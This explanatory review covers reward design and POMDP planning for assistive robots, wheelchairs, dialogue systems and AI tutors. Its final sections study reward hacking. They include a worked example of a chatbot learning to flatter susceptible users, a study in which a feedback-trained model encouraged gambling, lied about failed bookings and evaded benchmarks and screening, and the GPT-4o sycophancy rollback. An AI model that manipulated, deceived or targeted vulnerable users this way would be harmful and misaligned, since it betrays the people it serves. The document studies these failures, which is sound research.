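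Pineau and colleagues compared the POMDP with an MDP on three users whose speech was easy, average or hard to recognise. With the hardest speech, the MDP finished sooner because it asked no clarifying questions, but it made many more errors and users gave it lower scores. A second test compared two POMDPs, one that penalised every action equally and one that penalised wrong movements more than questions. The POMDP with unequal penalties made significantly fewer errors, especially with the users who were hardest to understand. Three users are too few to show how large either effect would be in general.

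Pearl then took part in 12 test scenarios with six residents of a retirement community near Pittsburgh. It delivered every reminder and needed no outside help. In 11 scenarios it led the resident to the appointment. In the other, the resident told it she didn't need assistance, so it returned to its base.

The trial had no comparison group, and planning was only one reason for its success. In earlier visits, the speech recogniser had worked poorly and the robot had moved at a fixed speed, which frustrated people. The researchers then gave the touch screen a larger role and made the robot match each person's pace, which could be as slow as 5 centimetres a second.

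### Predicting where a wheelchair user is going

Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake (2008), in *POMDP-based Long-term User Intention Prediction for Wheelchair Navigation*, designed a wheelchair that predicts its user's destination, so that the user can steer roughly and leave the fine control to the chair. The chair's position on a map of rooms and junctions is known, but the system must infer which of six rooms the user wants. At each point on the map, it reads the joystick, updates its belief about the destination and drives to the next point. The reward is −1 for each move and +100 for reaching the destination.

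Suppose the kitchen is to the left of a junction, the bathroom and television room are to the right, and all three are equally likely destinations. If users push the joystick left 85% of the time when they want to go left and 10% of the time when they want to go right, one left push raises the probability that the user wants to go to the kitchen from 0.33 to 0.81. For someone with a tremor, those figures might be 60% and 30%, and the same push would raise the probability only to 0.50.

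Taha and colleagues therefore planned to calibrate the joystick for each user and to learn the user's regular routes from a record of their trips. Doshi and Roy pointed out in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* that a POMDP's many parameters are hard to specify from knowledge of the task alone.

The wheelchair system reached the correct room in all 289 test trips. But the trips were simulated, and the researchers had used the same trips to build the model, so the perfect score doesn't show that it could predict a real person's next journey. The researchers also gave examples of successful runs on a real wheelchair. Even with better data, the belief would cover only the rooms on the list, so if the user wanted to go somewhere new, the system would still infer that they were heading for one of the listed rooms.

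*A POMDP Framework for Modelling Human Interaction with Assistive Robots* (Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake, 2011) describes a later version that also estimated the user's satisfaction and competence. The model had 9,000 combinations of 50 map points, six destinations, five immediate intentions, two levels of satisfaction and three of competence. The researchers solved it with Symbolic Perseus, the solver that COACH used.

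The system interpreted joystick movement between map points as dissatisfaction and no movement as satisfaction, and its reward function penalised actions that left the user dissatisfied. This makes sense for someone who can easily correct the chair, but a person who is too tired to push the joystick, or has given up trying, produces the same evidence as a contented one. The model included a "reliant" category for users who depend heavily on the chair, but a user's competence had no direct effect on the satisfaction variable, so the people least able to object could appear the most satisfied.

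### Sharing control of a robot arm

In shared control, the person and the system steer the robot at the same time. This is useful for robot arms, which can move in more directions than a joystick. The Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, has six directions of movement and rotation, so a user with a two-axis joystick has to switch between three modes. People who own such arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

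Many shared-control systems first predict a single goal, such as one object on a table, and help only once they are confident about it. A common version, blending, mixes the user's command with the command an automatic controller would give, and gives the controller more weight as confidence rises. The mixture can be worse than either command. For example, if the user steers left around an obstacle and the controller steers right, the average goes straight into it. Help can also arrive too late, because the system may be unable to tell which of several nearby objects the user wants until the arm has almost reached it.

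Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used a POMDP to help before the goal is clear. The arm's position is known and the goal is hidden. The system infers the goal by assuming that people usually choose efficient movements, so an input counts against a goal to the extent that it wastes effort on the way there. In the version used in their experiments, each joystick input u gives goal g this weight:

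weight = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

V_g(x) is the lowest cost of reaching goal g from the arm's current position x, and Q_g(x, u) is the lowest cost if the user makes input u first. Suppose a cup and a block are equally likely goals, and the user pushes straight towards the cup. If this push adds 1 to the cost of reaching the block, the weights are 1 for the cup and 0.37 for the block, so the probability of the cup rises to 0.73. A second such push raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95.

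The system counts only the user's inputs as evidence of their goal. If it also counted the arm's movement, it could start moving towards the cup, treat that movement as a sign that the user wanted the cup, and raise its estimate of that probability without any new evidence from the user. COACH had a similar problem when it credited its prompts for actions people had already begun.

The system also assumes that users steer as if it were not helping them, but people react to its help. Some participants in the 2015 study stopped steering in directions where the robot was already going the right way, and made only small corrections.

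### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

The system now has a probability for each goal, but working out the best plan for every belief is impractical when the arm can move continuously. Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimisation, or QMDP:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a), summing over every goal g

Each Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then doing whatever is best for goal g. The system averages these costs, weighted by its belief about the user's goal, and chooses the action with the lowest average. It only has to solve the problem as if each goal were known, so it can update the arm's movement 50 times a second.

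If the cup is directly to the left of the arm and the block directly to the right, and the user is equally likely to want either, the assistance toward one cancels out the assistance toward the other and the robot waits for the user. When the probability that the user wants the cup reaches 0.73, the arm moves left with 46% of full assistance (0.73 minus 0.27). If both objects are ahead, the arm can move forward from the start, even while both are equally likely.

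The approximation is too optimistic because each Q_g is calculated as if the goal will be known from the next step onward. For instance, if the cup and the block are each 10 centimetres from the arm, in opposite directions, the estimated travel distance is 10 centimetres. But if the arm moves 2 centimetres towards the cup before the system identifies which object the user wants, the total is 10 centimetres for the cup and 14 for the block, an average of 12.

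For the same reason, the system never takes an action just to gather information. One of the approximations that Zhang and colleagues tried for their tour guide has the same weakness. In the voicemail example, suppose the system could also wait, without losing points or learning anything. If we ignore discounting, hindsight optimisation assumes that the system will know the caller's wish at the next step whatever it does now, and will then earn 5 points. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 5 points and asking only 4, because asking loses a point. Saving or deleting at once is worth less than 5 unless the system is certain. An uncertain system would therefore wait forever, even though it could only learn the caller's wish by asking.

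Shared control usually avoids this problem because the user keeps moving the joystick. Javdani and colleagues also saw an advantage in not seeking information. A robot that sought it might have to move to where the user's inputs would best distinguish between the goals, even if the user didn't want to go there, and they expected people to find that frustrating. The approximation is less suitable for someone who can give only occasional inputs, since a well-timed question could save a lot of effort.

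### Faster and easier, but with less sense of control

The 2015 study compared the POMDP with blending. Ten people with experience in robotics used each method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the POMDP and moved the joysticks less, but felt significantly less in control. They tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (the POMDP). With so few participants, this preference could be chance. One participant said they were a little faster with the POMDP but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

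Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) then tried a harder task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a Kinova Mico to spear pieces of food with a fork, and the analysis included 22 of them. Each person tried each of four methods five times: direct control, blending, the POMDP and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the piece of food itself.

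| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts | More with the POMDP than with blending or direct control; no clear difference between the POMDP and full autonomy |
| Time | Shortest with full autonomy, then the POMDP; no clear difference between blending and direct control |
| Joystick movement | Least with full autonomy, then the POMDP, blending and direct control |
| Sense of control | Greatest with direct control, then blending, the POMDP and full autonomy |
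| Liking and ranking | The POMDP above blending; no other clear differences |

Blending did badly because it was confident enough to help only 31% of the time, and took 29 seconds on average to become that confident. By then users had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. The POMDP could help with that from the start because the fork had to point down for every piece.

Javdani and colleagues also tested the method on a task where the person and the robot moved separately. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the robot had to predict which box the person would choose next so that it could work on another. With the POMDP, people spent less time waiting and less time with a hand too close to the robot's. The results for total time were mixed, partly because the system that predicted one goal could use faster motion-planning software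 once it had selected that goal.

### What the robot should minimise

The cost function in the arm experiments measured progress towards the goal, so it's not surprising that the POMDP saved time without making people feel in control. The 2015 version also penalised departures from the user's command, but Javdani and colleagues later pointed out that, with the approximation they used, this penalty has the same effect as adding the robot's preferred movement to the user's. The robot therefore doesn't pull less when the user resists. If it pulls the arm towards the cup at 3 centimetres a second, a user who wants to stop the arm has to push the other way at the same speed.

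This affected accuracy as well as comfort. When the camera got the position of a piece of food slightly wrong, some users tried to correct the fork, but the POMDP kept moving it back to the wrong place. Javdani and colleagues suggested detecting when this happened and reducing the assistance.

Choosing a different measure would not solve the problem by itself. Judging systems on speed and effort alone would favour full autonomy, but one user complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Judging them on users' sense of control would favour direct control, which was slow and took the most effort. Users leaned towards blending for picking up objects and towards the POMDP for eating. Ratings also depend on whom people blame for mistakes. Five of the eight people who experienced a failure under full autonomy criticised the algorithm, but when people shared control,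 they did not blame the system even for its own alignment errors.

One reasonable approach is to include speed and effort in the objective and add a penalty for overriding the user. The right penalty will vary from person to person, since some people in the 2015 study happily let the robot do most of the work while others fought it. Javdani and colleagues suggested learning a separate cost function for each user.

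These studies don't show how much control people with disabilities would give up for easier movement. In an earlier study, people with spinal cord injuries preferred more control, but the methods compared took about the same time, so they didn't have to give up speed for it. Someone who needs the robot to eat independently may accept a larger loss of control than an able-bodied volunteer would, or may value the remaining control more.

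## What should such a system be rewarded for?

A designer has to decide how bad a needless prompt is for someone washing their hands, or how much control a wheelchair user should give up for an easier trip. These are judgements about what is good for the user, who often has no say in them. The designer writes them into the reward function as numbers, and the system then plans as if the numbers were correct.

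The same call can score well or badly depending on the measure. Singh and colleagues gave the example of someone who asks NJFun, the telephone guide to New Jersey, for a winery near Lambertville that is open in the morning. Suppose the system recognises only the time and searches for anything in New Jersey that is open in the morning. The results include the winery along with many other places. Under the strict measure that the researchers used to train NJFun, this call scores −1, the same as a complete failure. It scores 1 out of 3 under a measure that gives partial credit, and 2 out of 3 under a measure of recognition accuracy. Which measure is fairest depends on how much trouble a long list causes the caller.

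Averaging over all calls also gives more weight to the most common kinds of call. NJFun's learned policy raised the completion rate from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks, when callers had some practice, but the rate fell from 66% to 55% on the first two. The fall could be due to chance, but even a real drop would have been outweighed in the average, because each person made twice as many practised calls as unpractised ones.

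### Task success minus length

The Cambridge dialogue systems used a very common reward of 20 points for a successful call minus one point per turn, so one success counts as much as 20 turns of the caller's time.

Suppose a system is about to book a table and has a 0.90 chance of having understood the request. Asking the caller to confirm would raise this to 0.94. The extra 0.04 is worth 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points, but the question takes one turn, which loses 1 point, so the best policy skips it. Over 100 calls, this policy saves 100 turns and causes four more failures.

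Skipping the question may be sensible for restaurant bookings, but the policy would also skip it when ordering medicine, because the reward gives every failure the same zero. A designer can change this by subtracting extra points for a wrong order, though someone still has to choose how many. In this example, any penalty above 5 makes the question worthwhile.

The same reward can also disadvantage people who are hard to understand. Suppose the recogniser makes many errors with a caller's accent, so that continuing the call would take 15 more turns and succeed 60% of the time. Continuing then has an expected reward of 12 − 15 = −3, so a system that can end the call scores higher by hanging up.

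Scoring a call also poses a practical problem, because judging whether the system succeeded requires knowing what the caller wanted. In experiments, the researchers set the task, so they can check. With real callers they can't, so they have to predict success from the call or ask the caller.

### Predicting satisfaction with PARADISE

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2011, first published in 2000) considered three simple rewards: user satisfaction, task completion and user effort. None seemed adequate alone. Making callers confirm everything they say takes effort and annoys them, and doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. Satisfaction doesn't measure whether the system helped the caller complete the task.

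PARADISE, a method that Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997, combines these measures in one formula:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ), summing over every cost i

Here κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)) measures task success, where P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that were conveyed correctly, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or of repair utterances, which deal with misunderstandings. N expresses each measure as the number of standard deviations from its average, which puts them all on one scale.

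To set the weights α and wᵢ, researchers ask a sample of callers how satisfied they were, then use regression to find the weights that best predict the answers. They can then score new calls without asking anyone, provided they can still measure task success.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for two train timetable systems. Agent A confirms details with separate yes/no questions, while Agent B puts its guess into the next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?"

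| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Users for whom every detail was right | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Average satisfaction (from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| PARADISE performance | −0.44 | +0.44 |

Agent B gets the higher score even though it fails twice as many people. The fitted weights were 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repairs, so raising κ from 0.65 to 1 counts for about as much as removing six repair utterances. A caller might accept that trade when checking train times but shouldn't when ordering medicine. The regression can only reflect how callers felt when they answered the survey, before they had experienced the consequences of any errors. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks.

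Walker then used PARADISE as the reward for ELVIS, a system that reads email over the phone. ELVIS learned from 219 calls by 73 people, and its learned policy did significantly better with six new users than the exploratory policy it had used in training. This baseline was weak, like NJFun's, because the exploratory policy chose among its options at random.

According to Young and colleagues, when researchers fit such formulas, success and length are usually the most important predictors of satisfaction. That is why most statistical dialogue systems use the simpler reward. But satisfaction doesn't always rise with success. Callers didn't rate NJFun's learned policy significantly higher than the random one, even though it completed more tasks.

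### Asking users whether the call succeeded

Users' answers are unreliable when they are asked directly whether a system gave them what they wanted. Young and colleagues observed that many people say it gave them everything they asked for just to be polite, while others expected far too much and so say it didn't. They also cited evidence that crowd workers, recruited online and paid to make test calls, don't rate their calls accurately. They thought that learning from real users might have to wait for technology that could measure a caller's emotions. Even that technology would miss some failures, since a caller who has unknowingly been given the wrong address will sound content.

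A user's rating can be right even when an objective check disagrees with it. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a test caller assigned to get the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant. The caller asked only for the number, got it, and reported success. The objective check recorded a failure because the system never gave the address. If the caller had been calling for themselves and wanted only the number, the rating would have been right.

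The Cambridge group had dealt with such conflicts by training only on calls where the rating and the objective check agreed. This wasted many calls and still required knowing the task. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) replaced both measures with a neural network that predicts whether a call succeeded. For each turn, the network receives the caller's most likely dialogue act, the system's belief state, the system's action and the turn number. At the end of the call, it estimates the probability that the system provided everything the caller asked for. If this is above 0.5, the policy gets its 20 points.

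The researchers trained the network on simulated calls, where the true goal is available. With 18,000 training calls, it judged more than 93% of other simulated calls correctly. They then used it to train dialogue policies with crowd workers, and compared these with policies trained only on calls where the two older measures agreed. The network's policies learned from 500 calls, while the older method required about 850 calls to yield 500 usable ones. In a final test, callers reported success in 89.5% of calls with the network's policies and 84.9% with the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the network's policies did at least as well, and training them did not require information about the task.

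However, the network's record of what the caller said comes from the speech recogniser, which can be wrong. If the recogniser mistakes "north" for "south" with high confidence and the caller doesn't object, the dialogue may look successful in the record.

The 2016 system went back to asking users whether a call had succeeded, rather than relying on simulated calls to judge success. It used a Gaussian process to estimate the chance that a call had succeeded from the ratings of similar calls, allowing for errors in those ratings. After an initial period, it asked for a rating only if its estimate was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it used its own prediction as the reward.

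The system asked for a rating in only 454 of its 2,550 training calls. Later in training, callers reported success in 90.9% of its calls, compared with 87.1% for a system that treated every rating as correct. The difference was statistically significant.

These figures look better than the model's record on failures. In the 2,096 calls where it relied on its own verdict, callers rated 204 as failures, and the model recognised only 52% of them. The policy therefore got full marks for about 98 calls that callers considered failures. The model agreed with callers about 95% of the time overall, but a model that called every one of those calls a success would have agreed 90% of the time. Asking only when uncertain also means that the system never finds out about its confident mistakes. (The researchers knew about them because they collected ratings for all the calls.)

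Another weakness of both studies is that they judged the finished policies by callers' reports of success. If those reports are too unreliable to train on without correction, they are also a poor measure of the result.

### Correct answers and learning

The obvious way to reward a tutor is to count the student's correct answers. Suppose a student knows skill A and gets 90% of questions on it right, but doesn't know skill B and gets only 20% of those right. As in the earlier fractions example, each question on B, with feedback, has a 30% chance of teaching the skill, after which the student gets 90% of B questions right too. The tutor has 20 questions to ask.

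| Plan | Expected correct answers | Chance the student knows B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions on A | 18.0 | 0% |
| 5 on B, then 15 on A | 16.1 | 83% |
| 20 questions on B | 15.7 | 99.9% |

A tutor that earns a point per correct answer asks only about A, however long the course is and however far ahead the tutor plans. Teaching B can at best give it questions that the student gets right 90% of the time, and it already has those in A. Until the student learns B, each question on it earns 0.7 of a point less on average than a question on A. The policy would change only if something else in the course forced it to, such as a limit on the number of questions about A.

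If the tutor instead earns a point for each skill the student knows at the end, the first plan scores 1.00 and the second 1.83, so the tutor teaches B. But nobody can observe mastery directly. If the tutor uses its own estimate, errors in the student model become errors in the reward. With the knowledge-tracing model described earlier, a student who gets every question wrong still ends with an estimate of about 0.34, so the tutor would earn about a third of a point even if it had taught the student nothing.

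A later test, on questions the tutor didn't choose, avoids that problem. But it gives only one score per student, perhaps weeks after the decisions that led to it, so a system needs many students to learn which of its choices helped. Practice answers are tempting to use instead because they arrive every minute.

An experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey showed how much performance in practice can differ from learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes how some of the students practised mathematics with GPT-4 while others practised without AI. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. All the students later took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant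 Do Worse on Tests* reported the practice results.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Correct answers in practice | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | Little or no harm |

Students tended to use GPT Base as a "crutch", in the researchers' word. A developer who judged it by practice answers would have concluded that it was helping, when its users ended up worse at the subject than if they had never had it. GPT Tutor's practice score would also have misled the developer. Its students got more than twice as many answers right in practice, but the main benefit Bastani and colleagues found on the test was that they avoided the harm done by GPT Base. Nobody had trained either version to maximise correct practice answers, so the experiment doesn't show what such training would produce, but it does show that judging a tutor by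 practice answers can favour one that reduces learning.

Later evidence is mixed. FutureEd's *From the Field* described a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, but the paper had not been peer reviewed. In a study of trainee chemistry teachers, *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, those who prepared with AI had a better attitude to learning afterwards than those who prepared by reading, but designed worse lessons. A reward based on their attitudes would have favoured the method with the worse results. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

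Other studies found benefits. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, and learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint. A 2026 study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, concluded that AI can help students manage their own learning if it isn't allowed to supply answers. Together with the GPT Tutor result, these findings suggest that the form of the help matters a great deal. A count of correct practice answers would rise whether a hint taught the student something or the student copied an answer.

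### Time spent with the system

Engagement usually means how long or how often people use a system. Rewarding it can favour long dialogues, which a reward of success minus length penalises. If each turn adds a point instead of subtracting one, a ten-turn call earns 10 points for its length, and a telephone service could raise its score by being slow.

Rewarding engagement is easier to justify in teaching, because a student who drops out learns nothing more from the course. The researchers who tested the online course described earlier measured dropout as well as learning. The time students spend on a course isn't enough on its own to tell whether they stayed because they were learning, enjoying the exercises or stuck. A system may also increase that time by changing what its users want or do.

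### The case for letting users decide

User ratings are quick to collect, while expert assessments take much longer and are hard to obtain. NJFun asked callers to say "good", "so-so" or "bad" before they hung up, which took a few seconds. Even uncorrected ratings can train a reasonable policy. In the 2016 comparison by Su and colleagues, the system that took every rating at face value did about as well after 400 to 500 calls as the system that allowed for errors (90.7% against 91.7% reported success), though it fell behind later.

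Ratings can also reflect personal preferences. Some callers like a system to confirm often because it reassures them that they've been understood, while others find this tedious. A formula with one set of weights has to compromise between them, but a system that learns from each person's ratings could treat them differently.

The strongest argument for giving users' preferences weight in the reward is that people are often the best judges of what they want. The woman in the COACH trial who said "No thank you" to the soap was expressing a preference, but a reward for completed steps would count her refusal only as a failure. Someone could think she should have used the soap and still object to a reward that gives her answer no weight. Users can be wrong about what is good for them, but designers can be wrong about it too, and they know less about the users' lives.

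The argument is weaker when the user can't yet see the result. A caller knows at once whether the system recognised the word "Boston", but not whether the restaurant it recommended is any good. Asking again after the meal would give a better answer, though fewer people would reply.

Missing ratings can also distort the result. Suppose 80% of calls succeed, and 70% of satisfied callers stay on the line to rate the call but only 30% of dissatisfied ones do. The success rate among rated calls will then be about 90%. If a new policy makes more of the dissatisfied callers hang up early, the score will rise further even though the service hasn't improved.

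Each reward can track the user's benefit, but under different conditions:

| Reward | When it tracks benefit |
|---|---|
| Task success minus length | The system can verify the user's real goal, and failures are about equally serious |
| Predicted satisfaction | The weights come from similar users doing a similar task, and satisfaction reflects the result |
| Direct ratings | Users can see the result when they rate it, and those who don't reply are similar to those who do |
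| Correct answers | The system doesn't choose how hard the questions are, and students answer without help |
| Later test scores | The test covers what the student needs, and the student takes it without the system |
| Engagement | Continued use is itself beneficial, or necessary for the benefit |

Rare but serious mistakes need a separate penalty, because an average can hide them. Suppose one call in a thousand ends in a dangerous error, and each of those callers gives a rating of 1 instead of 5. The average rating falls by only 0.004. A friendlier greeting that raised it by 0.01 would more than offset that drop.

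## Can a system raise its reward by changing or exploiting the user?

All the rewards in the previous section depend on the user, through ratings, answers, completed tasks or continued use. A system that can change the user can therefore change its own reward. A standard POMDP already allows this, because the user's goals, knowledge and mood are part of the hidden state, which the system's actions can change. The Bellman equation includes later rewards in an action's value, so an action that moves the user into a more rewarding state has a higher value if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss.

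Tutors depend on this. A tutor that earns points for mastered skills sets hard questions because they change what the student knows. The student wants that change, and the designer chose the reward to bring it about. But the equation works the same way when nobody asked for the change, or when the system gains by exploiting the user as they are:

- Changed preferences. If people who believe in conspiracy theories watch more videos, a service that earns points for viewing time gains by turning a casual viewer into a believer.
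- Dependence. Suppose a lonely person talks to a chatbot five times a week, and the system earns a point each time. If it encourages them to join a club, and they then talk to it only twice a week, it loses three points a week for having helped.
- Exploitation of susceptible users. Some people reward flattery or bad advice. A system can gain from this without changing anyone, by working out who they are and treating them differently.

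A mistaken observation model can create the same incentive. In Taha and colleagues' wheelchair system, a still joystick counted as evidence that the user was satisfied, so a policy that wore users out until they stopped correcting it would have earned high reward.

### How better inference leads to targeting

The following example is invented. A chatbot can either answer plainly or flatter the user. Plain answers earn an average reward of 0.6 from everyone. Flattery earns 0.95 from susceptible users and 0.3 from others, who find it irritating. If the system's belief that a user is susceptible is p, the expected reward for flattery is:

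0.95p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.65p

This is more than 0.6 when p is above about 0.46.

Only 2% of users are susceptible, so a system that can't tell users apart answers everyone plainly. Flattering everyone would earn an average reward of 0.313. But suppose the system can detect independent cues, such as repeated requests for reassurance, each four times as common among susceptible users as among others. Each cue it detects then multiplies the odds that the user is susceptible by four.

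| Cues observed | Belief that the user is susceptible | Expected reward for flattery | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.31 | Answer plainly |
| One | 0.08 | 0.35 | Answer plainly |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.46 | Answer plainly |
| Three | 0.57 | 0.67 | Flatter |

Flattering users who show all three cues barely changes the average score. Suppose 80% of susceptible users and 20% of others show each cue. Among 10,000 users, about 102 of the 200 susceptible ones show all three, and so do about 78 of the others. Flattering these 180 people raises the average from 0.600 to 0.601, but about half the susceptible users stop getting plain answers. If the system identified susceptible users perfectly, it would flatter all 200 of them and nobody else. The average would rise only to 0.607, and the 78 users whom the flattery had irritated would have no reason to complain.

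A system that plans ahead has another incentive to flatter, because the user's reaction can show whether they are susceptible. After two cues, flattering the user once loses 0.14 on average. If the reaction reveals for certain whether the user is susceptible, the system can expect to gain about 0.09 on each later turn, which recovers the loss within two more turns. Even with no cues, a system that expects more than 41 further turns with each user would earn the most reward by trying flattery on everyone. This is the same value of information that made it worthwhile to ask the voicemail caller a question.

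### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to do this from feedback alone. (The lead author is Marcus Williams, not the Jason Williams who described the travel-booking system.) They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and put it in four settings:

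| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user made the harmful choice and had a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users made that choice |
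| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised her plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

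In those runs, every user gave exploitable feedback, which is implausible for people who want help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, where most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

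The profiles described exploitable users as gullible or overdependent, which gave the chatbot a strong hint about which users were exploitable. Further runs removed this hint and used equal numbers of exploitable and other users. When the profiles differed only in whether the user preferred red or blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to use the conversation itself to identify exploitable users, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with other users.

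So the chatbot can learn to use an arbitrary cue, but these runs don't show that it could pick out a 2% minority from conversation alone. If half of all users are exploitable, the chatbot needs very little evidence about any one of them, and with the rewards in the invented example it would flatter everyone from the start.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and both did less than they had hoped. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

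In the second, another language model screened the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them. The screening model's input showed that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

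Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's. We should expect this if the behaviour is targeted, because a test without the cues that identify exploitable users won't trigger it. Pass/fail grading can also miss sycophancy that isn't targeted. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that nearly 19% of responses passed despite scoring high for sycophancy.

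Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

### Whose preferences should count?

Another possible solution is to choose a better objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model called a Dynamic Reward MDP. In this model, the user has a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The user may score the same event differently in different states, and the system's actions can change the user's state.

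In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If showing him nothing scores zero, the system's total breaks even after two conspiracy theories and is 100 points ahead after three. A system that maximises that total and plans at least three steps ahead will make Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he would have refused at the start.

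We can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad. If the system were an exercise coach and Bob hated running until he tried it, the calculation would be the same, but many people would approve of the result. Carroll and colleagues concluded that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

They compared eight objectives, counting as influence any difference from how the user's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing:

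| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each reward, judged by the user's preferences at the time | Influence pays if later approval outweighs the first objection |
| All rewards, judged by the user's final preferences | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| All rewards, judged by the user's initial preferences | The system may hold the user to views they would have outgrown |
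| All rewards, judged by the preferences the user would have developed without the system | The system can't help the user develop better ones |
| Each reward judged at the time, but with no influence on preferences allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The next reward only | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the system can do less |
| All rewards, judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still influence the user away from it |
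| Only policies that every possible version of the user finds at least as good as having no system | A single objecting version can rule out useful help |

Optimising for the user's initial preferences is unsafe, even though the system would gain nothing from making the user easier to please. Carroll and colleagues showed this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, so a system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He then hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps pushing him to write because his original self would have wanted that.

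The unanimity rule in the last row has the opposite problem. A student who dislikes mathematics might not want a tutor now, but be glad of one after a year of lessons. Under the rule, the student's present objection is enough to stop the tutor from teaching. Carroll and colleagues recognised that influence may be the main benefit of tutors and therapy chatbots. Their examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. But the difficulty would remain even if the system knew exactly how every version of the user would judge each action, so more data alone would not solve it.

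Limiting how far ahead the system plans is only a partial solution. A system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to show Bob his first conspiracy theory. But planning further ahead helps the system avoid clickbait, because misleading headlines attract clicks today and lose the user's trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

Carroll and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified model in which the user has two cognitive states and can move from the first to the second but not back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could earn without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the loss from influencing the user occurs only once while the gain repeats on every later turn.

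### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version the next day.

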